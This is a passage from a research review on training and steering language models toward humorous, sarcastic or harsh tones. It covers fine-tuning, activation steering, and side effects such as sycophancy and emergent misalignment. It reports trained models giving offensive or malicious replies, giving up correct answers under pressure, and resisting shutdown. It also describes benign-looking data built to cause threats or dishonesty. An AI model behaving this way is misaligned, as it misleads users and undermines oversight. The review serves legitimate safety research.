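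One of the published failures reads as if the Neurotic had written it. Given a headline about snow closing schools, a trained model describes a narrator sweating in a grocery shop who worries about food prices, then icy roads, then surviving without fresh produce. The headline came without a persona prompt, so the model seems to have learned the anxious voice from the training jokes.

The safety rules in the persona prompts carried over less reliably. All six prompts prohibited racism and jokes at the expense of vulnerable groups, but after supervised training the model responded to a headline about police stations without officers in Ethiopia with a joke about the hygiene of Ethiopians. The student's training data included the jokes that the teachers wrote under these rules, but not the rules themselves. The judge could label a joke offensive only if the joke lost its comparison, so the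 labels would not have shown how often offensive jokes won.

Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned their best model further on 998 jokes by the comedian Shaun Eli, and its rating fell from 1084 to 653. They suggest that stand-up depends on live delivery. The resulting model evidently did not learn Eli's tone. It mostly wrote riddles that begin with "Why did", including one about a dispute with China that relies on stir-fried rice, kung fu and chopsticks.

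### Sarcastic comments with the slurs removed

Social media has plenty of sarcasm to train on, but also plenty of abuse, which Karabassis (2025) tried to filter out in *Enhancing humour in Large Language Models*, a student project at the University of Edinburgh. Karabassis collected 5,000 Reddit posts with replies, half of them from a dataset of sarcastic comments. Three filters removed offensive words, phrases linked to bias, and texts that a toxicity classifier flagged. Some crude replies remained, including one in which a commenter claims to be the other person's "hooker".

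Karabassis fine-tuned Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models on the filtered set. Model judges then rated replies to 100 posts on a scale of 1 to 10 while simulating a taste for each of the four humour styles. Gemma's average funniness rating rose from 2.3 to 4.6 under the affiliative taste and from 2.1 to 4.9 under the aggressive taste. DeepSeek's rating fell from 5.7 to 4.4 under the affiliative taste but hardly changed under the aggressive one (4.5 and 4.6).

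Sharper replies from the sarcasm training could explain both patterns, but Llama gained most under the self-defeating taste, and a judge with a taste for aggressive humour can still rate a harmless joke highly. The replies also became shorter, with DeepSeek's average falling the most, from 47 words to 12. Karabassis scored the untrained models with only two of the five model judges, so the averages before and after training may not be comparable. The project shows that training on a few thousand filtered comments can change how a model jokes, but not whether the filters kept the sarcasm while reducing the hostility.

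### How many examples a tone needs

A much simpler tone may require only 100 training examples. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained models to sound conversational when a voice assistant reads their answers aloud. They had a Gemini model write questions about Wikipedia passages and answer them in a chatty style. They then compared the fine-tuned models with models that were given only a detailed prompt.

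With the prompt alone, 29.4% of GPT-4o mini's answers and 45.6% of GPT-4.1 mini's were conversational enough. Fine-tuning on 100 examples raised both shares to about 90%, and fine-tuning on 9,000 raised them to nearly 98%.

With 100 examples, a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored anywhere from 23% to 95%, depending on the training settings. Marquardt and Brule write that most configurations passed 90% with this few examples, but in their detailed results only 3 of the 18 Llama 1B configurations did. With 1,000 examples, 11 of the 18 did. A developer with 100 sarcastic replies should therefore expect to try several learning rates before deciding that more examples are needed.

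The study measured tone with the Flesch reading-ease score, which depends only on sentence length and syllables per word. An answer passed if it scored at least 60, so an insult such as "You are so dumb. Go home." would pass. The score does not measure warmth, sarcasm or self-mockery, which depend on meaning and are probably harder to learn than short sentences. Marquardt and Brule expect their result to hold for other styles but did not test any. Their sponsor, Restack, sells software for running fine-tuned models.

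Their results and those of Maiya and colleagues both favour fine-tuning over prompting, but each study tried only one kind of prompt, mostly on small models. Small models are often poor at following long instructions, and GPT-4.1 mini already followed the same prompt better than the older GPT-4o mini. Larger models can do better still. In *Open Character Training*, the student models learned from sarcastic and remorseful replies by a larger model, which was given its character in a prompt. HumorGen's training jokes also came from prompted models. For developers who can afford to run a large model, a prompt may be enough to produce the tone. Fine-tuning is then mainly useful for getting the same tone from a cheaper model, or for making the tone harder for users to remove.

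## Steering tone through a model's internal activations

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations as it writes. This requires access to those activations, so ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude can't do it. Researchers have tried it on humour, rudeness, anger and defeatism, mostly in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The closest these experiments come to self-deprecation is a persona called "loser", which is defeatist but doesn't joke.

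### Making a vector and adding it

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which later layers use in turn. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues published a procedure for finding persona vectors in this stream. The developer writes some instructions that call for a trait and others that call for its opposite, and the model answers the same questions under both. The vector v is the difference between the two averages:

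v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

While the model writes, the developer adds v to the activation h at a chosen layer, for every new token:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the writing away from the trait.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose that humorous replies have an average activation of (4, 2) and serious replies have an average of (1, 2). Then v is (3, 0). If the current activation is (2, 1) and α is 1, steering moves it to (5, 1).

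Now suppose that the model's rudeness depends on how far the activation extends along another direction, r = (0.6, 0.8). Before steering, that distance is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8. The developer steered only toward humour, but rudeness nearly doubled because the two directions are not at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is 0.6. Each step toward humour therefore adds 0.6 of a step toward rudeness.

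The developer could subtract the part of v that lies along r, which leaves (1.92, −1.44). Adding this vector moves the activation to (3.92, −0.44) and keeps rudeness at 2.0, but the first number, which stands for humour here, rises by only 1.92 instead of 3.

Steering is less predictable in real models because later layers transform the activation in complicated ways. As in preference training, steering also carries over unintended differences between the two sets of replies, such as extra insults or exclamation marks in the humorous ones.

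### Humour and rudeness in OLMo 3

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for humour, impoliteness, evil and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They worked mainly with OLMo 3 7B because its developers released copies from many points in its training.

The early copies were base models, which continue a text but do not reliably follow instructions. The researchers therefore described a character called Alex and had the model finish sentences such as "If Alex was asked to explain how a computer works". In the descriptions for humour, Alex either looks for a joke in everything or considers humour a distraction. In those for politeness, he either takes great care over people's feelings or thinks pleasantries waste time.

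Each trait had five pairs of descriptions and 20 unfinished sentences. GPT-4.1 mini scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both. They then removed the character descriptions and steered the model on 20 new sentences. The table gives the average change in the trait score when the model was steered with vectors from the same version.

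| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Humorous | Impolite |
|---|---|---|
| Finished base model | +5.3 | +38.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | +23.3 | +2.5 |
| After preference training | +11.0 | +17.8 |
| Final chat model | +8.6 | +20.6 |

The rudeness vector had a far larger effect on the base model than the humour vector, but the two effects are not directly comparable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled the rudeness vector to 0.5 times the length of a typical activation and the humour vector to only 0.3 times, and they applied the two at different layers. After supervised fine-tuning, the humour vector had the larger effect, and the small change in rudeness could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the rudeness vector's weaker effect to the polite examples used in fine-tuning.

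The results also suggest that humour takes more skill than rudeness. A usable rudeness vector appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.2% of training, but humour was still hard to steer when training ended. Humour was easier to steer in a second model, Apertus 8B, so part of the difficulty may be specific to OLMo.

Vectors from the finished base model also worked on the final chat model, though weakly, raising humour by about 1 point and rudeness by about 10. A developer who wants a funny chat model would do better to extract the vector from the chat model itself.

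To check that the direction mattered, the researchers added random vectors of the same length and vectors they made after shuffling the trait labels. These had almost no effect on humour or rudeness, but they lowered sycophancy in most tests, so even an arbitrary vector can have unintended effects.

The evil and impolite vectors shifted similarly during training, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues think the two traits may be intertwined inside the model. They do not discuss any overlap between humour and rudeness. They also report each vector's effect only on its own trait, so their results can't show whether the humour vector made the model ruder or the impolite vector made it more malicious.

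To find out whether the humour vector also makes jokes ruder, a developer would have to score the jokes themselves for rudeness. Measuring the angle between the humour and rudeness vectors would not be enough, because vectors that point in quite different directions can produce much the same behaviour. The researchers made three evil vectors, from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, yet all three made the model's writing more evil.

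### What readers noticed

A model judge scored the outputs in that study, but people may perceive tone differently. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had 190 people rate texts by an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B, which they steered toward anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Anger was the closest they came to hostility, and they did not test humour, sarcasm or self-mockery.

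The vectors came from about 54,000 Reddit comments that other researchers had labelled by emotion. Each vector was the average activation for one emotion minus the average for the other categories, and it was added at every layer. Each participant read 48 responses to one prompt, such as "Write a letter to your parents", covering all six emotions at eight strengths, and rated the emotions and comprehensibility of each text from 0 to 7.

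| Strength | Anger: intensity | Anger: comprehensibility | Disgust: intensity | Disgust: comprehensibility | Fear: intensity | Fear: comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 5.66 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Diallo and colleagues recommend a steering strength of around 0.15, where the texts were still almost as easy to understand as before. But at that strength, perceived anger rose by less than one point. A developer who wanted readers to notice the anger would need about 0.25 and would lose some clarity. Increasing the strength from 0.25 to 0.35 added little perceived anger but lowered comprehensibility by another point. Joy peaked at 0.30 and then declined, while surprise never increased.

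The abstract makes the control look stronger than it was. It gives effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear right after the claim about moderate strengths, but these measure the difference between target emotions. The effect sizes for steering strength were 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear.

The anger vector also raised other emotions. At a strength of 0.25, readers rated the texts 2.95 for anger and 2.57 for disgust, up from 0.70 without steering, while perceived joy fell from 2.43 to 0.66. The vectors for anger and disgust may overlap, or people may also read angry writing as disgusted. An automatic classifier detected little of the extra anger and mainly rated the texts as more disgusted, so a developer who relied on it would have misjudged the tone.

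In an example from Diallo and colleagues, steering a model toward anger changed what happens in a story more than how the model tells it. Asked about a typical family in the 1980s, the unsteered model describes bacon at breakfast and board games after dinner. With the anger vector at 0.2, the parents can't afford new clothes for the children, the mother does the laundry by hand, and the father spends his evenings drinking beer, but the narration is fairly calm. The example doesn't fit well with their comparison of style to a filter that changes the phrasing but leaves the facts alone. Such a change does no harm in an invented story, but in a factual answer it could mislead the reader.

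### Steering three attention heads

Strong steering can also wreck the writing. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Steering at the Source* with six traits, including humorous, evil and loser, using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their published examples, a system prompt told Qwen to be humorous or defeatist, and they also added the matching vector to the residual stream. The humorous replies are about recycling and the defeatist ones about a missed deadline. A model judge scored each reply from 0 to 100.

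| α | Humour | Coherence of humorous reply | Defeatism | Coherence of defeatist reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

The prompt alone produced nearly all the humour. Steering at α = 1 raised the humour score by 3 points and lowered coherence by 33. At α = 2.5 the reply consisted largely of the word "like", but the judge still gave it 55.9 for humour, so a researcher who measured only humour would have considered it moderately funny.

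Standard tests also missed the collapse. For every trait except hallucination, Qwen's and Llama's scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths that made their prose unreadable. MMLU does not require a usable reply, so it had the same weakness in *Open Character Training*.

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to intervene because it mixes tone with all the other information the model uses, so they looked for where the traits first arise. In each model, the persona vectors changed direction sharply after one layer's attention step, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Several attention heads carry out this step in each layer, and the researchers calculated how much each head's output contributed to the layer's persona vector.

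Three heads stood out in each model, and the researchers named them Style Modulation Heads. When they switched off the most influential heads in this layer and two nearby ones, Qwen largely stopped following instructions to adopt a persona, but its coherence hardly changed. They then added vectors to the three heads alone and compared the results with adding vectors elsewhere in the same layer.

This reduced the damage to coherence. The researchers calculated the average trait score that each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, while steering the residual stream or the whole attention output reached between 17.8 and 29.6. Across 12 tests per model, each adding or removing one of the six traits, steering the three heads gave the best result 11 times for Qwen and 9 times for Llama. Maiya and colleagues' finding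 that trained characters were more coherent than steered ones predates this method.

The advantage was smaller for the loser persona. In Llama, steering the three heads scored 53.8, and the alternatives scored 40.4 to 50.6. With a stricter scoring method, steering the whole attention output did slightly better than steering the three heads, at 24.9 against 23.2.

This persona lacks jokes, but its more important difference from self-deprecating humour is that it mostly explains faults away instead of admitting them. Only one of its five instructions is for the model to downplay its own abilities, and that instruction also covers the user's prospects. The others are to expect failure, recommend giving up, or blame bad luck and unfair systems. In the example about the missed deadline, the unsteered reply already assures the user that "It's not really your fault, right?" The result shows that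 steering can make a model discouraging, but it is little evidence of whether steering can make a model expose its own faults.

It is less clear whether steering the three heads also preserves the model's other abilities. Izawa and colleagues write that, for personality traits such as humour, steering the heads preserved knowledge and instruction-following best. But they also report, in a caption, that residual-stream steering did better on MMLU when they added a trait. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, the influential heads were spread over several layers, so a developer would have more places to search and adjust.

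The same three heads carried the humorous, evil and loser traits. Steering only those heads can change tone without affecting grammar or general knowledge, but whether it adds humour without malice still depends on the vector the developer adds to them.

### Why a vector works on some inputs and fails on others

A vector's effect can vary widely between replies, which the average doesn't show. In OLMo, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that one evil vector raised the average score by 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 26.5. The unsteered scores averaged only 1.5, so they could hardly fall. Most continuations must therefore have changed little while a few became very malicious. A comedy host with this pattern would be mild most of the time and occasionally vicious.

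Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reviews 2024 experiments in which steering vectors worked on average but did nothing for some questions and had the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun then uses Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality to find out why some traits respond to steering more reliably than others.

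One good predictor was how well the training examples agreed with each other. Each pair of examples, one with the trait and one without, gives a difference in activations, and the vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs give (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each. If they give (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2), the average is (0.5, 0), which has a similarity of only 0.24 with each, so the vector hardly resembles either of the changes it is supposed to produce.

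Humour may be a trait of the second kind. A pun, an insult and a joke about one's own cooking might each differ from a serious reply in a different way, and the average of those differences could represent each of them poorly. That would fit the small effect of the humour vector in OLMo, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues do not report how consistent the differences were across their examples. If so, a vector made only from self-deprecating jokes should steer more reliably than one for humour in general.

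Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the activations with and without the trait formed two clearly separate groups along the vector. Developers can check both properties before they generate any text. Rewording the training prompts may not help much, because seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same traits. These results come from an old model that chose between two answers, so they may not apply fully to newer models that write whole jokes.

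### Target and hostility inside the model

None of these four studies separated the target of a joke from its hostility. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a definition of impoliteness that includes making the other person feel unwelcome or foolish, which ties the hostility to the listener. Their humorous trait covers wordplay with no target.

The impoliteness scores do not show who the target is either. In one continuation from an early copy of OLMo, a character insists that he is not dumb, and another replies, "Maybe I am". The passage also mocks someone for not having a clue. The judge gave it 81.5 for impoliteness, a score that does not distinguish the insult from the self-doubt.

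Steering only for more humour may also change the target of the jokes, as in the recycling example from Izawa and colleagues. Without steering, the jokes are about bottles, batteries and a cat. At α = 1, the reply also includes a joke about the user feeling like a "recycling nincompoop". This is one reply, and the insult is mild, but a vector that made users the target more often would be a problem for an assistant.

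Researchers could test this with four sets of jokes on the same premises: mild and harsh jokes about the speaker, and mild and harsh jokes about someone else. If S and O stand for the average activations of jokes about the speaker and about others, the two vectors would be:

Target: (S_mild + S_harsh)/2 − (O_mild + O_harsh)/2

Hostility: (S_harsh + O_harsh)/2 − (S_mild + O_mild)/2

Adding the target vector should increase the share of jokes about the speaker without making the jokes crueler, and human raters could check this. The researchers could also compare S_harsh − S_mild with O_harsh − O_mild. If the two differences pointed in very different directions, the model would represent harsh self-mockery differently from an attack on someone else, and a developer would probably need a separate hostility control for each.

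## Experiments on the side effects of training a tone

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer and found that the models then made more factual mistakes. They also trained three of the models to sound cold, which did little or no harm. They did not test jokes, sarcasm or self-mockery, so the cold models are the study's closest match to harshness.

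### Warm and cold assistants

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer tone while keeping its meaning and facts. GPT-4o's instructions, which appear in the preprint, were to use caring language and write as if to a trusted friend, but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance, which goes beyond tone. For example, telling a user who is worried about a headache "I'm sure you'll be fine" is friendly but also makes a medical prediction.

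The researchers fine-tuned Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations, then asked each model questions from four tests. All five models made more errors after the training. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models or conditions, because the average increase was 7.4.

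The gap between the warm and original models changed when the researchers added personal remarks to the questions. A sentence expressing sadness widened it from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2, and anger made no clear difference.

Some prompts also included a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The gap was 6.8 points without a false belief, 11 with one, and 12.1 with both a false belief and an emotional remark. The warm models made many extra mistakes even when the user stated no false belief, so sycophancy explains only part of the damage.

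Standard tests mostly did not detect this side effect. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and a maths test, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

For the cold comparison, the researchers rewrote the same replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, depending on the model and condition, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Removing warmth thus seems to do little harm to accuracy, and may even improve it.

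Training on hostile or sarcastic replies could still reduce accuracy, even though training on cold replies, which are short and neutral, does not. A cold reply to the flat-Earth user would correct the mistake in one sentence. A hostile reply would also call the user an idiot, and a sarcastic one might agree that the Earth is flat and rely on the user to get the joke.

A self-deprecating tone might cause a different problem, because an assistant that learns to call itself useless may also learn to give up a correct answer when a user objects. Researchers could test this by presenting Maiya and colleagues' remorseful model with the false beliefs that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

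*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a later paper, examines training on ShareGPT, the conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues also used. It attributes much of the loss of accuracy to the change of training data, not to the warm rewriting. This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which also learned from ShareGPT conversations but stayed accurate. Cold rewriting may have hidden the damage by making the answers more direct, and Llama 70B did become slightly more accurate after cold training. Ibrahim and colleagues could have checked this by also training models on the original replies.

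### Swearing, excrement and emergent misalignment

Another worry about training a rude tone is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) also produced it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes the same effect after training on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects. Researchers usually test for it by asking open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and having a judge model score the answers. Small models trained on the data from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* gave misaligned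 answers 40% of the time, compared with 6% in earlier work.

Insecure code and wrong answers can be harmful in themselves, but two experiments posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025 used replies that were only vulgar.

The forum user megasilverfist described one of these experiments in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. Megasilverfist had a model write short answers about Wikipedia topics, then had another model add frequent swearing without changing the facts. Two models checked the results and rejected any that were hostile to the reader, derogatory about a culture or speculative. Megasilverfist then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the roughly 2,000 answers that remained.

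Fine-tuning changed more than the model's vocabulary. When a user said they were bored, the reply was a much cruder version of "don't be a coward about it", followed by an offer of help. When a user offered to grant it one wish, the model generated a request for help tracking down a woman who had left the narrator. Fine-tuning also made its answers less coherent.

The model judge's scores exaggerated the problem. It gave both of these replies 0 out of 100 for alignment with human values, although it had been instructed to ignore profanity. Megasilverfist read the 75 lowest-rated replies and found ten that were clearly malicious and two that were selfish but not malicious. A comparison model without the profanity training gave no malicious replies. These labels are one person's judgement, though relatives checked ten of them, and they cover only the lowest-rated replies, so they do not give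 an overall rate.

The result still matters for harsh humour because the model insulted its users even though the filters were supposed to remove hostility toward the reader from the training data. Unless the filters missed many insults, training on vulgar words was enough to make the model more hostile toward its users.

The other experiment, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, used 200 harmless answers about excrement, written by Claude Sonnet 4. One answer, to a question about what someone might find on a pavement, is "Dog poo". After training on these, GPT-4.1 nano occasionally gave harmful answers that had nothing to do with excrement. Some expressed a wish to hack into government systems or encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products. Such answers were rare among the 1,600 collected, but more common than those from the original model or from a control model trained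 on ordinary answers to the same questions.

The post goes too far in concluding that almost anything can trigger emergent misalignment. In the comments, Owain Evans, a researcher on the insecure-code study, notes that even fine-tuning on benign data can produce misaligned answers 1–2% of the time. Another commenter points out that training on secure code or on popular aesthetic preferences did not cause the effect. The post's experiment changed the subject of the answers more than their tone, so the swearing experiment is a better guide to what else a model might learn when trained to be a rude comedian.

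### Side effects of ordinary-looking data

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) chose eight behaviours, including threatening the user and resisting shutdown, and searched for training data that would cause each one while looking like ordinary questions and answers. A developer might expect trouble from 2,000 answers full of swearing, but would see no such warning in this data.

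In one of their search methods, a model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another model turns each description into about 150 questions and answers. The researchers train a small Qwen model on each dataset and measure how often the behaviour appears. Model judges also rate how harmless the data looks. The search keeps the best descriptions, makes small changes to them and repeats the process for 40 rounds. This method and three others produced 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 of them passed a final check by a different judge.

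One of the behaviours, "acting distressed", covers how a model reacts when a user is rude about its work. The model may respond with self-deprecation, despair or repeated apologies, or with anger, sarcasm or insults aimed at the user. The behaviour therefore overlaps with both self-mockery and hostility, though it involves no jokes. The researchers found 1,279 datasets that caused it, more than for any other behaviour. One of these datasets consisted of everyday questions, yet the model trained on it answered criticism with repeated apologies. Because the definition combines self-criticism with attacks on the user, readers can't tell from the totals which of the two is easier to cause by accident.

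Many of the effects were small. One dataset for threatening behaviour includes a request to summarise *Pride and Prejudice* and a question about the offside rule. After training on it, 3 of the model's 96 replies scored above zero for threats. In one case, the user demanded correct recipe measurements and threatened to report the conversation, and the model replied that it would report the user if they made a mistake. This may be less a threat than a sign that the model, which is very small, confused who was supposed to convert the measurements.

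In a follow-up test, the researchers repeated the training on 540 datasets and applied a stricter standard. Only 66% of the datasets caused their intended behaviour again. Those that did also caused four other behaviours on average, most often resistance to shutdown. The researchers suspect that training made the model more willing to answer questions about shutdown directly instead of giving stock disclaimers.

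People were poor at predicting the side effects. When 21 machine-learning researchers read samples of the data, they correctly identified a behaviour that the dataset caused 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. A developer who reads a few hundred sarcastic replies and finds nothing alarming has therefore learned little about the side effects of training on them. But Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for bad cases, and one of their search methods alone involved training on about 190,000 datasets, so their results don't show how often an ordinary dataset causes trouble. The researchers do cite a case from a commercial model, in which training data on business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

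### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference training made OLMo 3 7B more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged, although nobody had designed the data to cause this. They tested the model at different stages of its training by asking multiple-choice questions it could answer, then objecting to its correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model abandoned its correct answer 12.5% of the time before preference training and 31.6% of the time afterwards.

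The preference data contained almost no examples of this behaviour. Only 11 conversations, out of about 260,000 examples, involved a user correcting a fact. When just one of the two replies endorsed a user's false claim, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to lie in which models wrote the replies. For about half of the data, OLMo's developers had always marked the answer from Qwen3 32B as better than the answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model also gives in to objections more often (13.6% of the time, against 0.6%). Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo on different pairs of models and compared each version's rate of giving in with

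ln(s₊ / s₋),

where s₊ is the rate of the model that wrote the preferred replies and s₋ is the rate of the model that wrote the rejected ones. The correlation was 0.83. The table shows some of the versions.

| Training | Gives in to a vague objection | Gives in when the user names a wrong answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.5% | 97.5% | 56.3% |
| Standard preference data | 31.6% | 96.7% | 57.5% |
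| Qwen3 32B preferred to 0.6B | 38.1% | 98.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B preferred to 32B | 0.6% | 81.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 14B preferred to 4B | 24.5% | 98.5% | 57.5% |
| Replies from a pool of 23 models | 21.1% | 97.0% | 57.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies | 21.3% | 98.2% | 58.0% |

Blank and colleagues report the results for vague objections as their main result. The standard data made OLMo more sycophantic in those conversations. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo already gave in 97.5% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase.

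The formula also has exceptions. Qwen3 14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B (5.3% against 6.7%), so training OLMo to prefer the 14B model's replies should have made it give in less often, but its rate nearly doubled, to 24.5%. OLMo may partly be learning the difference between a more capable and a less capable writer, and picking up sycophancy as one of several habits that come with it. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because training OLMo to prefer OLMo 2 7B to the larger but less sycophantic OLMo 2 32B raised the rate to 17.9%.

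The same could have happened in Maiya and colleagues' character training, which always ranked the larger teacher's replies above the student's. If the teacher gave in to objections more often than the student, the student could have learned to do so along with the sarcasm, even if no sarcastic reply in the data agreed with anyone. Comparing the sarcastic student with one trained on the same teacher's ordinary replies would separate the effect of the sarcasm from that of imitating the teacher.

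*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) instead attributes the pressure toward sycophancy during training to the instructions given to the model judge, and describes the signals in preference data as mixed and largely appropriate. Both explanations may be right for different training methods. No judge compared the replies in the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B pairs, so a badly written rubric cannot explain the part of OLMo's sycophancy that comes from those pairs.

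### Why a tone might change other behaviour

A model uses many of the same weights for its tone and for everything else, so training one could disturb the other. In LoRA, the small set of added weights may have too little room to store a narrow habit, such as writing insecure code in response to certain requests, so training might produce a simpler and more general change instead. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* tested this with larger sets of added weights. The model still became misaligned, so lack of room cannot be the only cause.

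Ibrahim and colleagues' prompting experiment is also evidence that damage to the weights doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. They put the warmth instructions in a system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and up to 12 for Llama 70B when the user stated a false belief, although the effect was weaker and less consistent than after fine-tuning.

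Training on text that is very unlike a model's normal output may weaken its safety training, but this alone does not explain the misalignment caused by the answers about excrement. Those answers were more surprising to GPT-4.1 nano than the control answers, with a surprisal of about 6 at the start of training compared with 3. Another forum user rewrote them in mystical language, so that manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The mystical answers started at a surprisal of about 7 but caused less misalignment.

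Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the cause is human writing, in which warm language often accompanies a reluctance to contradict. A model that learns to write more warmly may therefore also become more reluctant to contradict. The accuracy of the cold models fits this explanation, as does the larger gap for sad users, since people often soften the truth for a struggling friend. If this explanation is right, the side effects of a hostile tone will depend on what accompanies hostility in the text a model has learned from. Insults often come with affection for the target in a comedy roast, but with contempt and bad reasoning in an online argument.

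A model may also infer a whole character from a manner of speaking. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Evans says the leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's idea of which character it is playing. Megasilverfist came to a similar view after reading the profane model's replies. Even the harmful ones sounded like a real person who swears a lot rather than the cartoon villain that other training data had produced. A later comparison of the models' activations found at least two distinct directions for misalignment.

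The best evidence for this explanation is a control in the original insecure-code study. Emergent misalignment did not appear when users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The code was still insecure, but the assistant writing it no longer seemed malicious. A fixed association between insecure code and malice would not easily explain why the stated purpose mattered. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also reports that sycophancy trained on medical advice spreads to four other subjects in a roughly regular way, as expected if the model had adopted a sycophantic character.

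The idea is harder to apply to the data of Ye and Blank and their colleagues. A reader cannot recognise a distressed or sycophantic character in recipes and history answers. The trained model might detect traces of one that people miss, or it might be copying many small habits of the model that wrote the replies. These experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Remedies in the training data

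Some remedies change the training examples so that the tone no longer appears with the unwanted behaviour. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote the users in their training conversations to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. In four models, this led to fewer harmful replies than ordinary warmth training did, and the models stayed warm. Tests of the models' activations suggested that the directions for warmth and compliance overlapped less, which fits the explanation that the side effects come from traits that occur together.

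Cheung and Yang report that ordinary warmth training weakens safety, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The training data may explain part of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues made refusals a sixth of their training conversations, so their models were also trained on warm refusals. A developer of a sarcastic assistant could include sarcastic replies that refuse a dangerous request, correct a mistake or give an accurate medical answer. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, found that training on a particular style can weaken a model's safety, and that adding a small amount of safety data in the same style prevented this better than other defences.

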